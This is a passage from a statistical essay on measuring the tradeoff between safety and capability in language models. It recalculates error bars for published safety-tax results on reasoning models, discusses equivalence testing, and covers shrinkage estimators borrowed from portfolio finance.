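| 10% | −0.71 | −0.52 |

Releasing only the better half of models is enough to turn a modest positive correlation between safety and capability scores into a negative one. Testing only the leading models, or listing only the top entries on a benchmark, can have the same effect.

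The negative correlations between safety and capability in *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, may reflect a tradeoff, or the models tested may just happen to be about equally good overall. Across nine models, safety had a correlation of −0.35 with general capability and −0.83 with basic education. With so few models, the usual 95% intervals are wide, from −0.82 to +0.41 for general capability and from −0.96 to −0.37 for basic education, though the second excludes zero. Six of the nine models were indistinguishable on the overall score, but their safety scores differed by up to 19.5 points. If two models have the same total, the one that scores higher on safety must score lower on something else.

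### What measurement error does to a correlation

Independent errors weaken a correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904. If $\rho_0$ is the correlation between the true scores, the expected correlation between the measured ones is

$$\rho = \frac{\rho_0}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \dfrac{\sigma_{e,s}^2}{\sigma_s^2}\right)\left(1 + \dfrac{\sigma_{e,c}^2}{\sigma_c^2}\right)}},$$

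where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations of the true scores across models, and $\sigma_{e,s}$ and $\sigma_{e,c}$ are the standard errors of the measurements.

Measurement error barely weakens the correlation when the models are very different. If true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on both axes and the standard errors are 3 points, the correlation keeps 96% of its size. For versions of one model whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same standard errors cut the correlation in half, so a strong tradeoff of −0.8 would look like a moderate one of −0.4. Adding more models doesn't help, because their scores have errors too. A researcher who knows the standard errors can correct the correlation by dividing it by the fraction that remains (0.96 or 0.5 in these examples), but the corrected value is less certain than the original and can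 fall outside the range from −1 to +1.

Errors that affect both axes at once are more dangerous. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derived formulas for this case while studying biological measurements. Suppose that both axes have the same true variance. Let $\xi^2$ be the variance of the independent error on each axis and $\gamma^2$ the variance of the shared error, both as multiples of the true variance. Then

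$$\rho = \frac{\rho_0 \pm \gamma^2}{1 + \xi^2 + \gamma^2},$$

with a plus sign if the shared error moves both scores in the same direction and a minus sign if it moves them in opposite directions. In the table below, the total error variance on each axis always equals the true variance. In the last two columns, half of that error is shared.

| True correlation | All error independent | Half shared, same direction | Half shared, opposite directions |
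|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| +0.3 | +0.15 | +0.40 | −0.10 |

An error shared by both scores can hide a real tradeoff, create a false one, or reverse the sign of the correlation. If one judge scores the same response for both safety and helpfulness and likes its polished style, both scores go up. If a bug cuts off a model's answers, its capability score falls, but a judge may count the unfinished answers as harmless. Researchers can avoid most of these errors by measuring safety and capability on separate responses with separate judges.

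Separate judges don't help if the scoring rule links safety to capability. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so, as Wang and colleagues note, an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. The safest of their 18 models on this test was Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the weakest on GPQA. Incompetence can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral NeMo was weaker still and scored poorly on safety. *XL-SafetyBench* distinguishes refusing a harmful request from failing to carry it out. CroissantLLM, a small French model, complied with 8% of jailbreak attempts and properly refused 29%. In the other 63%, it avoided harm mostly by failing to engage with the request.

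### Changing one model at a time

The best way to avoid most of these problems is to train the same model in different ways and compare the results. Benjamin Plaut did this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, where all the training configurations lay close to one downward line.

He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much, and an unsafe agent guesses the amount. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores the finished transcript from 0 to 3 on both safety and helpfulness.

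Plaut started from four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. To get training data, he ran 27 models on every task and paired better transcripts with worse ones. He then trained each of the four models on these pairs for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for safety then helpfulness, for helpfulness then safety, and for the average of the two. He did this at two training strengths and with three random seeds. Each seed split the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing.

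He also took two precautions against shared error. The standard ToolEmu instructions for judging helpfulness partly reward safety, so he removed every reference to safety from them. Afterwards, the helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated across the training transcripts ($R^2 = 0.01$). He also used two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, and tested each model with the judge whose scores he had not used to train it, so that a model couldn't score well just by learning one judge's biases.

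These are the results for the stronger training, averaged here over the four models and both judges:

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both together | 1.67 | 2.13 |

In Plaut's experiments, safety training raised safety by about 1.0 points and lowered helpfulness by about 0.7. Plaut compared each trained model with its own starting point and found that the changes in safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated, with $R^2 = 0.77$ (a correlation of about −0.88). With a larger trainable add-on, $R^2$ was 0.75. Because each model is compared with itself, differences between developers can't produce this correlation. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the changes are large and each averaged score rests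 on more than 400 judged transcripts.

This is good evidence that this kind of training involves a real tradeoff between safety and helpfulness for these models, but weaker evidence that the tradeoff happens at a steady rate. Much of the correlation comes from the gap between versions with some safety training and versions with none. Training on helpfulness alone did not raise average helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show models gaining helpfulness by losing safety from their starting point. That result also complicates the paper's main finding, that 84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training. Plaut mentions the possibility that his helpfulness training was ineffective, though he doubts it.

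The size of the tradeoff depends heavily on the judge. Safety training lowered helpfulness by 1.03 points per point of safety gained in the models that Qwen 3 32B judged, and by 0.42 points in those that GPT-5 mini judged. The two groups also had different training data, so the judges may not be the only cause. With GPT-5 mini as judge, Phi 4's helpfulness rose from 2.20 to 2.30 and its safety from 1.30 to 2.02 after it was trained gently for helpfulness and then for safety. With Qwen 3 32B as judge, the same recipe lowered its helpfulness from 2.67 to 1.81.

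The 40 trained configurations in the correlation come from only four source models, so they amount to far fewer than 40 independent observations. The experiment also covers only one benchmark and one training method. The scoring builds in some of the tradeoff, because an agent that refuses a task outright typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. Joint training, the most obvious way to escape the tradeoff, had the least data, with 2,093 pairs from one judge and 3,580 from the other, compared with between 10,000 and 13,400 for training on a single goal. Plaut partly made up for this by going through the joint data three times, but he acknowledges that the shortage may explain the disappointing result.

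Plaut's paper also contains scores for 28 models and model variants that he did not train. Across these, safety and helpfulness are positively correlated, at +0.39 with Qwen 3 32B as judge and +0.53 with GPT-5 mini, and the correlation stays positive without the GPT-5 models. This is the pattern van Noordwijk and de Jong described, in which there is a tradeoff within each model but none visible across models. Among open-weight models, Plaut kept only those that performed reasonably well on the benchmark, but dropping weak models would be more likely to shrink a positive correlation than to create one. Some of the 28 did well on both axes, so the line is not a limit. With Qwen 3 32B as judge, GPT-5 scored 2.62 for safety and 2.49 for helpfulness, while the versions Plaut trained hardest for safety averaged 2.53 and 1.42.

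## The safety tax on reasoning models, recalculated with error bars

Much of the current discussion of the safety tax goes back to one experiment, in which Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) tested whether developers can make a reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of thought before answering) safer without making it worse at reasoning. They concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off". The paper has no error bars, but its percentages and test sizes are enough to calculate some.

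### The experiment

The main model was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues trained it separately on two safety datasets, using 1,000 examples and five epochs each time. They built one dataset, DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other, whose examples contain long reasoning about the request before the refusal.

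To measure safety, the researchers asked 1,000 harmful questions from a collection called BeaverTails, and a moderation model judged the answers. To measure reasoning, they used AIME24 (30 competition mathematics questions), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). All scores are percentages:

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
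|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Average accuracy fell by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal, to below that of the base model, and by 7.1 points with SafeChain. The safety gains, at 38 and 14 standard errors, are far too large to be chance. But the comparison between the datasets favors DirectRefusal, because its training questions and the test questions both came from BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal.

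"Unavoidable" is too strong a conclusion to draw from two datasets and one training method because, as discussed earlier, untried methods might do better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning might give different results.

### Adding the error bars

We calculated the standard errors here ourselves. The paper doesn't give results for individual questions, so we treated every score as if it came from a separate random sample of questions.

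1. Calculate the standard error of each score with the usual formula. For s1.1-32B this gives 8.9 points on AIME24, 3.5 on GPQA and 1.2 on MATH500.
2. For each test, combine the standard errors before and after safety training by adding their squares and taking the square root.
3. Combine the three tests in the same way and divide by three, because the average gives each test a weight of one third. For SafeChain,

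$$\text{SE} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{12.25^2 + 4.99^2 + 1.93^2} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}.$$

| | Fall with DirectRefusal | Standard error | Fall with SafeChain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| GPQA | 23.2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| MATH500 | 42.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Plain average | 30.9 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Average weighted by precision | 38.1 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1.8 |

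The 30.9-point fall is 7.6 standard errors, so random variation in the choice of questions can't explain it. The 7.1-point fall is only 1.6 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 15.8. AIME24 contributes 84% of the variance, and its 10-point fall amounts to three questions.

The last row of the table weights each test by the inverse of its squared standard error. For SafeChain, this gives MATH500 85% of the weight, GPQA 13% and AIME24 2%. The fall shrinks to 4.7 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 8.2, but is now 2.6 standard errors from zero.

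The two averages suggest different conclusions about the SafeChain tax, one that it might be zero and the other that it probably isn't, because they estimate different things. The plain average treats the three tests as equally important examples of reasoning, whatever their length, so the shortest one gives it a large error. The weighted average is the best estimate of the tax if training lowers scores by the same number of points on every test. Otherwise, it mostly measures the tax on MATH500.

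The SafeChain results are compatible with an equal loss on every test, though they are too noisy to be strong evidence for it. The DirectRefusal results are not compatible with equal losses, because the score fell almost 20 points more on MATH500 than on GPQA, a gap of 3.6 standard errors. So there is no general reason to expect equal losses, and the safest reading of the SafeChain result is that the model got somewhat worse at MATH500 and that its losses elsewhere are unclear. Counting questions gives a similar answer, since the model got 38 fewer right out of 728, a fall of 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.0.

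The slope of the frontier is even less certain. Based on the plain averages, SafeChain reduced reasoning by 0.24 points per point of safety gained, and DirectRefusal reduced it by 0.52. The interval for SafeChain runs from slightly below zero to 0.53, so these averages don't establish that it lost less reasoning per point of safety than DirectRefusal did.

### What per-question results would add

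Both versions of the model answered the same questions, so a paired comparison would give smaller standard errors. If the two versions' results had a correlation of about 0.34 or more, the 7.1-point fall would be significant at the 5% level. At a correlation of 0.5, the typical value in Wang's comparisons, the fall would be 2.2 standard errors.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test for comparisons like this. It ignores the questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. If the trained version lost $b$ questions and gained $c$, the test statistic is

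$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

On MATH500, the number of correct answers fell from 458 to 437. If the model lost 21 questions and gained none, $z$ is 4.6. At the other extreme, if it gained all 42 questions that the original model got wrong and lost 63 others, $z$ is 2.0. The evidence for a loss on MATH500 is therefore between borderline and very strong, and we would need the per-question results to narrow that range.

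### What repeated training would add

Those error bars exclude variation between training runs, because Huang and colleagues report only one run per dataset. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of just 1.6 points, the weighted fall of 4.7 points would no longer be significant.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much results can differ when training is repeated. The team, which included the original study's first author, trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal again with the same learning rate and number of passes.

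| | Original study: before | Original study: after | Repeat: before | Repeat: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| GPQA | 58.6 | 35.4 | 60.1 | 35.4 |
| MATH500 | 91.6 | 48.8 | 92.6 | 74.4 |

The GPQA results agree closely, but the trained models' MATH500 scores differ by 25.6 points, or 8.6 standard errors. In the repeat, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points over the three tests, about half the original figure. Both studies found a large safety tax, so there is little doubt that it exists for this dataset and model. Its size is uncertain, and the original standard error of 4.1 points doesn't include any of that uncertainty.

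The training run may not be the cause. Xie and colleagues graded the answers with GPT-4o mini and capped each response at 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and either choice could affect the scores. Grading alone can have a large effect. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its response.

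### The other two models

Huang and colleagues also trained two other reasoning models made from the same base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. For these they report only GPQA:

| | GPQA before | GPQA after | Harmful score before | Harmful score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, DirectRefusal | 55.6 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek, SafeChain | 55.6 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 42.1 |
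| LIMO, DirectRefusal | 49.5 | 34.8 | 29.5 | 1.2 |
| LIMO, SafeChain | 49.5 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal again lowered accuracy, by about three standard errors on each model. SafeChain did something different on each.

With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model answered two fewer of the 198 questions correctly, a fall of 1.0 point with a standard error of 5.0. Its harmful score fell by 8.6 points, almost four standard errors. On these numbers, the model became safer with no measurable loss of capability. Huang and colleagues argue that the tradeoff still holds because the safety gain was smaller than on the other models. But the gain on LIMO was even smaller, and a small safety gain is evidence of a tradeoff only if capability also fell.

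After safety training, LIMO answered 16 fewer questions correctly, a drop of 8.1 points, and its harmful score rose by 1.0 point. The drop in accuracy is 1.6 standard errors, and the rise in harmfulness is well within chance. If we ignore the noise, the trained version is worse on both axes, so the original dominates it. The training failed to make the model safer, so this result doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model safer.

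SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by an average of 5.4 points across all three models, with a standard error of 2.9 if the results are independent. That suggests some loss but doesn't establish it.

### The disagreement about SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues had reported the opposite. They found that training two reasoning models on SafeChain improved safety and preserved performance on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. Huang and colleagues said their own results contradicted this.

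The two teams tested different treatments, however. The full SafeChain dataset has 40,000 examples and includes harmless requests, which help a model keep following ordinary instructions. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, all harmful requests. They also suggest that their DeepSeek model lost so little because a DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, later trained five smaller models on the full dataset. Average accuracy on five reasoning and coding tests fell by 12.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B, but rose by 0.2 for Qwen3-8B. The two DeepSeek models lost less than the two small Qwen models: 1.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger DeepSeek model lost 5.9 points on MATH500, which is more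 than two standard errors.

Jiang and colleagues were roughly right about some models, particularly those similar to the source of the data, but SafeChain does not preserve reasoning in general. It doesn't always improve safety either. On Qwen3-8B, the overall safety score, which also counts over-refusal, fell from 83.3 to 79.3.

### Methods that report a smaller tax

Several papers from 2026 assume that safety examples written by another model pull a reasoning model away from its own way of reasoning. Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. On s1.1-7B, ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7%. This 30-point improvement is far too large to be due to chance, since three of the four tests had 500 or more questions. The remaining tax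 of 9.1 points is about six standard errors, which is also too large to be due to chance.

A more encouraging result in the same paper gets less attention. When Xie and colleagues used the rewritten examples to train only a small add-on to the model, average accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's, and the average safety rate on three tests rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. Training the add-on on the unmodified examples also preserved reasoning, but it left all three safety scores unchanged, so the low tax in that case means little.

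In *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own safety examples after an instruction to refuse, and a second model filters out the unsafe ones. The researchers also trained an add-on, and reasoning fell by only 1.0 point on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.5 on Qwen3-1.7B. Fu and colleagues reproduced the method but trained all of each model's parameters. They also proposed their own method, OPSA, in which the model answers freely and a copy of it that has seen an instruction to refuse or to help corrects each answer token by token. Their results, with reasoning first and the overall safety score in brackets, were:

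| Model | Before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 (59.8) | 44.3 (82.7) | 48.0 (88.2) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 (70.4) | 67.8 (89.9) | 72.0 (92.9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 (83.3) | 83.3 (96.1) | 86.6 (96.4) |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 61.2 (55.8) | 57.6 (69.2) | 60.9 (78.1) |
| DeepSeek 8B | 73.0 (67.0) | 71.1 (90.8) | 71.8 (93.1) |

ThinkSafe's tax on Qwen3-1.7B was 3.6 points in the reproduction, against 0.5 in the original paper. Both the tests and the strength of the training differed. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the harmful score fell by 54 points in the reproduction and by 24 in the original. The tax may have been smaller in the original simply because the training improved safety less.

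Averaged over the five models, scores with OPSA rose by about 2 points on two coding tests and fell by about 2 on three tests of mathematics and science. These changes partly cancel, so the overall average fell by only 0.4 points, but the mathematics and science average fell on all five models. The coding gains may have little to do with reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, the score on HumanEval, one of the coding tests, rose by 10 points with OPSA and by nearly as much with SafeChain, perhaps because safety training made the answers shorter and more of them fit under the length limit.

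Fu and colleagues sampled eight answers per question on the mathematics and science tests, which reduces the noise considerably. But they used one training seed throughout. They also picked each model's best checkpoint by its score on the same safety tests they report, so the safety scores are probably a little too high.

The boldest claim comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who say that their method is "effectively eliminating the safety tax". It uses reinforcement learning, and whenever a safety update conflicts with improving reasoning, it removes the conflicting part. The accompanying proof covers only the immediate effect of each small step and leaves room for losses to accumulate. Average scores on five tests changed as follows:

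| Size of model | Before | After | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 2.8 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 2.9 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 2.7 |

These standard errors, calculated as before, come mostly from AIME24. The results are less favorable on the longest test, the general-knowledge test MMLU, where the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 67.7% to 64.6% and a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. If Sun and colleagues used the full test of about 14,000 questions, both falls are more than three standard errors.

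SAVeR² also trains on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems alongside the safety data, and the gains from this extra training could hide a real safety tax. When Sun and colleagues left those problems out, the model scored 30.1% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, compared with 33.7% for the full method and 39.8% for the original model. A fair comparison needs a control that is missing here, the original model trained on the same problems without the safety data.

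Repeating a test doesn't help much if the score is insensitive. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) checked its single-run results on AIME24 and 100 questions from each of two other tests by giving models three attempts at each question and counting a success if any attempt was right. Suppose safety training lowers a model's chance of solving a question from 80% to 70% per attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in three falls only from 99.2% to 97.3%, so a 10-point loss appears as a 1.9-point loss.

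### Equivalence testing

The DeepSeek model's loss of 1.0 point on GPQA was far from statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a true loss of 9 points. An ordinary significance test assumes no difference, so a small or noisy benchmark makes it easy to conclude that there is no tax.

In equivalence testing, the researcher sets a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and assumes the true difference is at least that large unless the data rule it out. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for a loss and one for a gain. A model passes at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. Only a loss matters for a safety tax, so the test for a loss is enough.

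Singh developed this approach for compressed models, whose makers often say that compression does negligible damage. He audited 16 such claims. None stated a numerical margin beforehand, and none came with per-question results for the tests in question. His formula for the number of questions is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the margin and $d$ is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Singh presents this as the number needed for an 80% chance of passing both tests when there is truly no difference. In fact it gives an 80% chance of passing the test for a loss, but only a 60% chance of passing both. An 80% chance of passing both takes about 39% more questions.

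For the loss alone, these are the smallest margins that a harmless method would have an 80% chance of meeting:

| Test | Questions | Margin if versions disagree on 10% of questions | Margin if they disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 14.4 points | 20.3 points |
| GPQA | 198 | 5.6 points | 7.9 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
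| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |

The tests in Huang and colleagues' study therefore have too few questions to show that a tax is below 2 points, even if the true tax is zero. Showing this would take about 1,550 questions at 10% disagreement.

The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points between the languages. All 12 models tested passed, although four had a statistically detectable difference of up to 4.8 points. SafeChain's weighted fall of 4.7 points on s1.1-32B has a 90% interval of 1.8 to 7.6, so it would also pass at 10 points but fail at 5. A developer who would reject a 5-point loss should not treat passing at a 10-point margin as evidence that a method causes no meaningful loss.

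The result of an equivalence test on one trained model also applies only to that model. If scores vary across training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes about seven runs to show that a training recipe lowers scores by less than 2 points on average, even with unlimited test questions.

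## Shrinkage: moving noisy scores toward a common value

Shrinkage moves each score toward a common value, and moves noisier scores further. This helps when a configuration looks best partly through luck, because its score is then too high. Error bars show how uncertain that score is but don't change it.

### Stein's result

Suppose a researcher measures $k$ different quantities, each with the same standard error $\sigma$. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein showed that with three or more quantities, another method has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. He and Willard James published a simple version in 1961. Make any guess $g_i$ at each quantity, then move each measurement $x_i$ part of the way toward its guess:

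$$\tilde{x}_i = g_i + \left(1 - \frac{(k-2)\,\sigma^2}{S}\right)(x_i - g_i), \qquad S = \sum_j (x_j - g_j)^2.$$

The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of $k\sigma^2$. The James–Stein estimates always have a lower expected total, even if the guesses are bad, and it falls to $2\sigma^2$ if every guess is right. Pulling the measurements toward the guesses helps because errors spread the measurements out. On average, their squared distances from the guesses add up to $k\sigma^2$ more than those of the true values. The total error can still increase for a particular set of measurements, and individual estimates can get worse.

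A researcher with no guesses can shrink the measurements toward their average, as long as there are at least four of them, and replace $k-2$ with $k-3$. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages (hits divided by times at bat) of 18 baseball players over their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The formula moved each player's average 79% of the way toward the group average. Total squared error, on a scale that makes the noise equal for all players, fell from 17.56 to 5.01. Shrinkage improved the estimate for 15 of the 18 players.

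### How far to shrink

The same method has a more intuitive derivation, known as empirical Bayes. Suppose the true scores in a group vary around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and measurement adds errors with variance $\sigma^2$. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of a configuration's true score is

$$\tilde{x}_i = B\,m + (1-B)\,x_i, \qquad B = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

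The weight on the group mean is the share of the observed variance that is noise. $\tau^2$ is unknown, but we can calculate $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$ because it is the variance of the measured scores.

Suppose a group of configurations has an average score of 70 and an observed standard deviation of 5, and each score has a standard error of 3.2 points (about right for 200 questions). Then $B = 3.2^2/5^2 \approx 0.41$, and a measured score of 80 becomes $0.41 \times 70 + 0.59 \times 80 \approx 76$. With ten times as many questions, the same score would fall only to about 79.

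The observed spread is uncertain when the group is small. The James–Stein version allows for this by multiplying $B$ by $(k-3)/(k-1)$, so the score of 80 would become 76.3 in a group of twenty and 78 in a group of five.

If every configuration has the same standard error, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the same configurations lie on the estimated frontier, only closer together. If the standard errors differ, the order can change. Efron and Morris also shrank infection rates for 36 cities in El Salvador, adjusted for the ages of the people tested. The city with the highest measured rate fell to twelfth place because its rate was one of the least certain. A configuration that is on the frontier only because of a noisy score from a short test could drop off in the same way.

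### What shrinkage achieved in finance

In 1986 the economist Philippe Jorion applied Stein's idea to average returns, the inputs whose errors most harm portfolio choice. His estimator pulls every security's average return toward the return of the lowest-variance portfolio. This also moves the chosen portfolio toward the lowest-variance one, because investors would have no reason to hold any other portfolio if all securities had the same expected return.

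Jorion's simulations showed significant gains from shrinkage, but tests on real returns gave mixed results. Herold and Maurer (2006) list studies by Jorion and by Chopra and colleagues in which Jorion's method beat plain optimization, and two by other researchers that could not confirm the advantage. A large test on London stocks, *Estimation methods in portfolio selection and the effectiveness of short sales restrictions*, found that the method's relative performance was mixed. DeMiguel and colleagues included it among the 14 models that failed to beat equal weighting consistently. This is probably because shrinkage reduces the harm from noise but can't add information missing from a few years of returns.

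Shrinking covariances has a better record. Ledoit and Wolf (2003), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, start from the matrix $S$ of estimated variances and covariances and a much simpler matrix $F$, in which every pair of stocks has the same correlation. They then use the weighted average

$$\delta F + (1-\delta)\,S,$$

with a formula that estimates the best $\delta$ from the data. $S$ is right on average but noisy, while $F$ is steadier but probably wrong.

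They tested the method on US stocks from 1983 to 2002, re-estimating the covariances every month from the previous 60 months. They did not allow short sales. The information ratio below is the average return above a stock index divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

| Stocks | Information ratio, plain | Information ratio, shrunk | Standard deviation, plain | Standard deviation, shrunk |
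|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 1.24 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 8.53 | 5.77 |

Ledoit and Wolf made the return forecasts in this test by adding noise to the returns that really occurred, to imitate a skilled manager. Real managers may not reach these ratios, but the comparison between the two methods is fair because both used the same forecasts. With 500 stocks, the average excess return fell slightly, from 1.92% to 1.82% a year, so the whole gain came from lower risk.

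Some investors had unknowingly been shrinking their covariance estimates by ruling out short sales. *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (Jagannathan and Ma, 2003) proved that the lowest-variance portfolio without short sales is the same one an investor would get by lowering certain estimated covariances and then optimizing with short sales allowed. The lowered covariances are those of stocks that an optimizer would otherwise sell short because they appear to move most closely with the others. The highest estimates are often too high, so the ban can reduce risk even when the ideal portfolio would include short sales.

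With the ban in place, Jagannathan and Ma found that plain covariances did about as well as shrunken ones. Ledoit and Wolf still found a clear gain from shrinkage under the same ban, but their portfolios had to follow an index and use return forecasts, while Jagannathan and Ma's only had to minimize variance. De Nard, Ledoit and Wolf (2025) reported in *Improved Tracking-Error Management for Active and Passive Investing* that newer shrinkage methods significantly beat both plain covariances and simple rules that don't estimate covariances at all. Ledoit and Wolf invented the original method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

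Better estimates can still produce an overly optimistic frontier. Broadie's investors still expected too much even after he moved every estimated average return halfway to its true value. *Performance analysis and optimal selection of large mean-variance portfolios under estimation risk* (Rubio, Mestre and Palomar, 2011) shows mathematically that predictions for portfolios built from shrunken estimates also understate risk and overstate return without a further correction.

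A developer choosing a configuration faces mostly the same problem as Jorion, who estimated average returns from noisy data, because evaluation scores are also averages. But when those scores are less noisy than returns, they provide more information for the shrinkage estimate.

### Shrinking safety and capability

Shrinkage greatly reduces the winner's curse. In the earlier example of twenty identical versions, James–Stein shrinkage on each axis lowers the average best safety score from 94% to about 91% (the true value is 90%) and the average best capability score from 76% to about 71% (the true value is 70%). But the same versions still look non-dominated, so the frontier's shape is as misleading as before.

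The slope can also change, as in this invented example of five versions of one model. The standard error is 1.5 points for safety and 3 for capability. Each cell lists safety first, then capability.

| Version | Measured | Each axis shrunk separately | Both axes shrunk together |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 96, 66 | 95.4, 68 | 95.5, 66.4 |
| V2 | 93, 72 | 92.7, 71 | 92.2, 68.5 |
| V3 | 90, 66 | 90, 68 | 90.5, 69.6 |
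| V4 | 87, 70 | 87.3, 70 | 87.5, 71.6 |
| V5 | 84, 76 | 84.6, 73 | 84.3, 73.8 |

To shrink the two axes separately, we compute $B$ for each from the variance of its measured scores, which is 22.5 for safety and 18 for capability. Ignoring the correction for small groups to keep the arithmetic simple, $B$ is $1.5^2/22.5 = 0.1$ for safety and $3^2/18 = 0.5$ for capability, so safety differences shrink by a tenth and capability differences by half. Between V5 and V1, the capability lost per point of safety is 0.83 points in the measured scores and 0.46 in the shrunken ones. In general, separate shrinkage multiplies every slope by $(1-B_c)/(1-B_s)$, which makes the tradeoff look flatter when capability is noisier relative to its spread than safety is, and steeper when the reverse is true.

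This flattening is justified if true safety and capability are unrelated. If there is a real tradeoff, a version's safety score is also evidence about its capability. Shrinking the two scores separately leaves out that evidence and makes the tradeoff look smaller than it is.

**Together.** The alternative is to shrink both scores at once. Write $z_i$ for the pair of measured scores, $m$ for the pair of averages, $N$ for the covariance matrix of the errors and $\Sigma$ for that of the true scores. The estimate is

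$$\tilde{z}_i = m + \Sigma\,(\Sigma + N)^{-1}(z_i - m).$$

To estimate $\Sigma$, subtract the noise from the observed variances, which leaves 20.25 for safety and 9 for capability. The covariance between the measured scores is −13.5, and independent errors don't change it on average. The estimated correlation between the true scores is therefore

$$\frac{-13.5}{\sqrt{20.25 \times 9}} = -1.$$

The formula then places all five versions exactly on a line along which capability falls 0.67 points for each point of safety gained. All five are now non-dominated, including V3, whose measured scores were worse than V2's on both axes.

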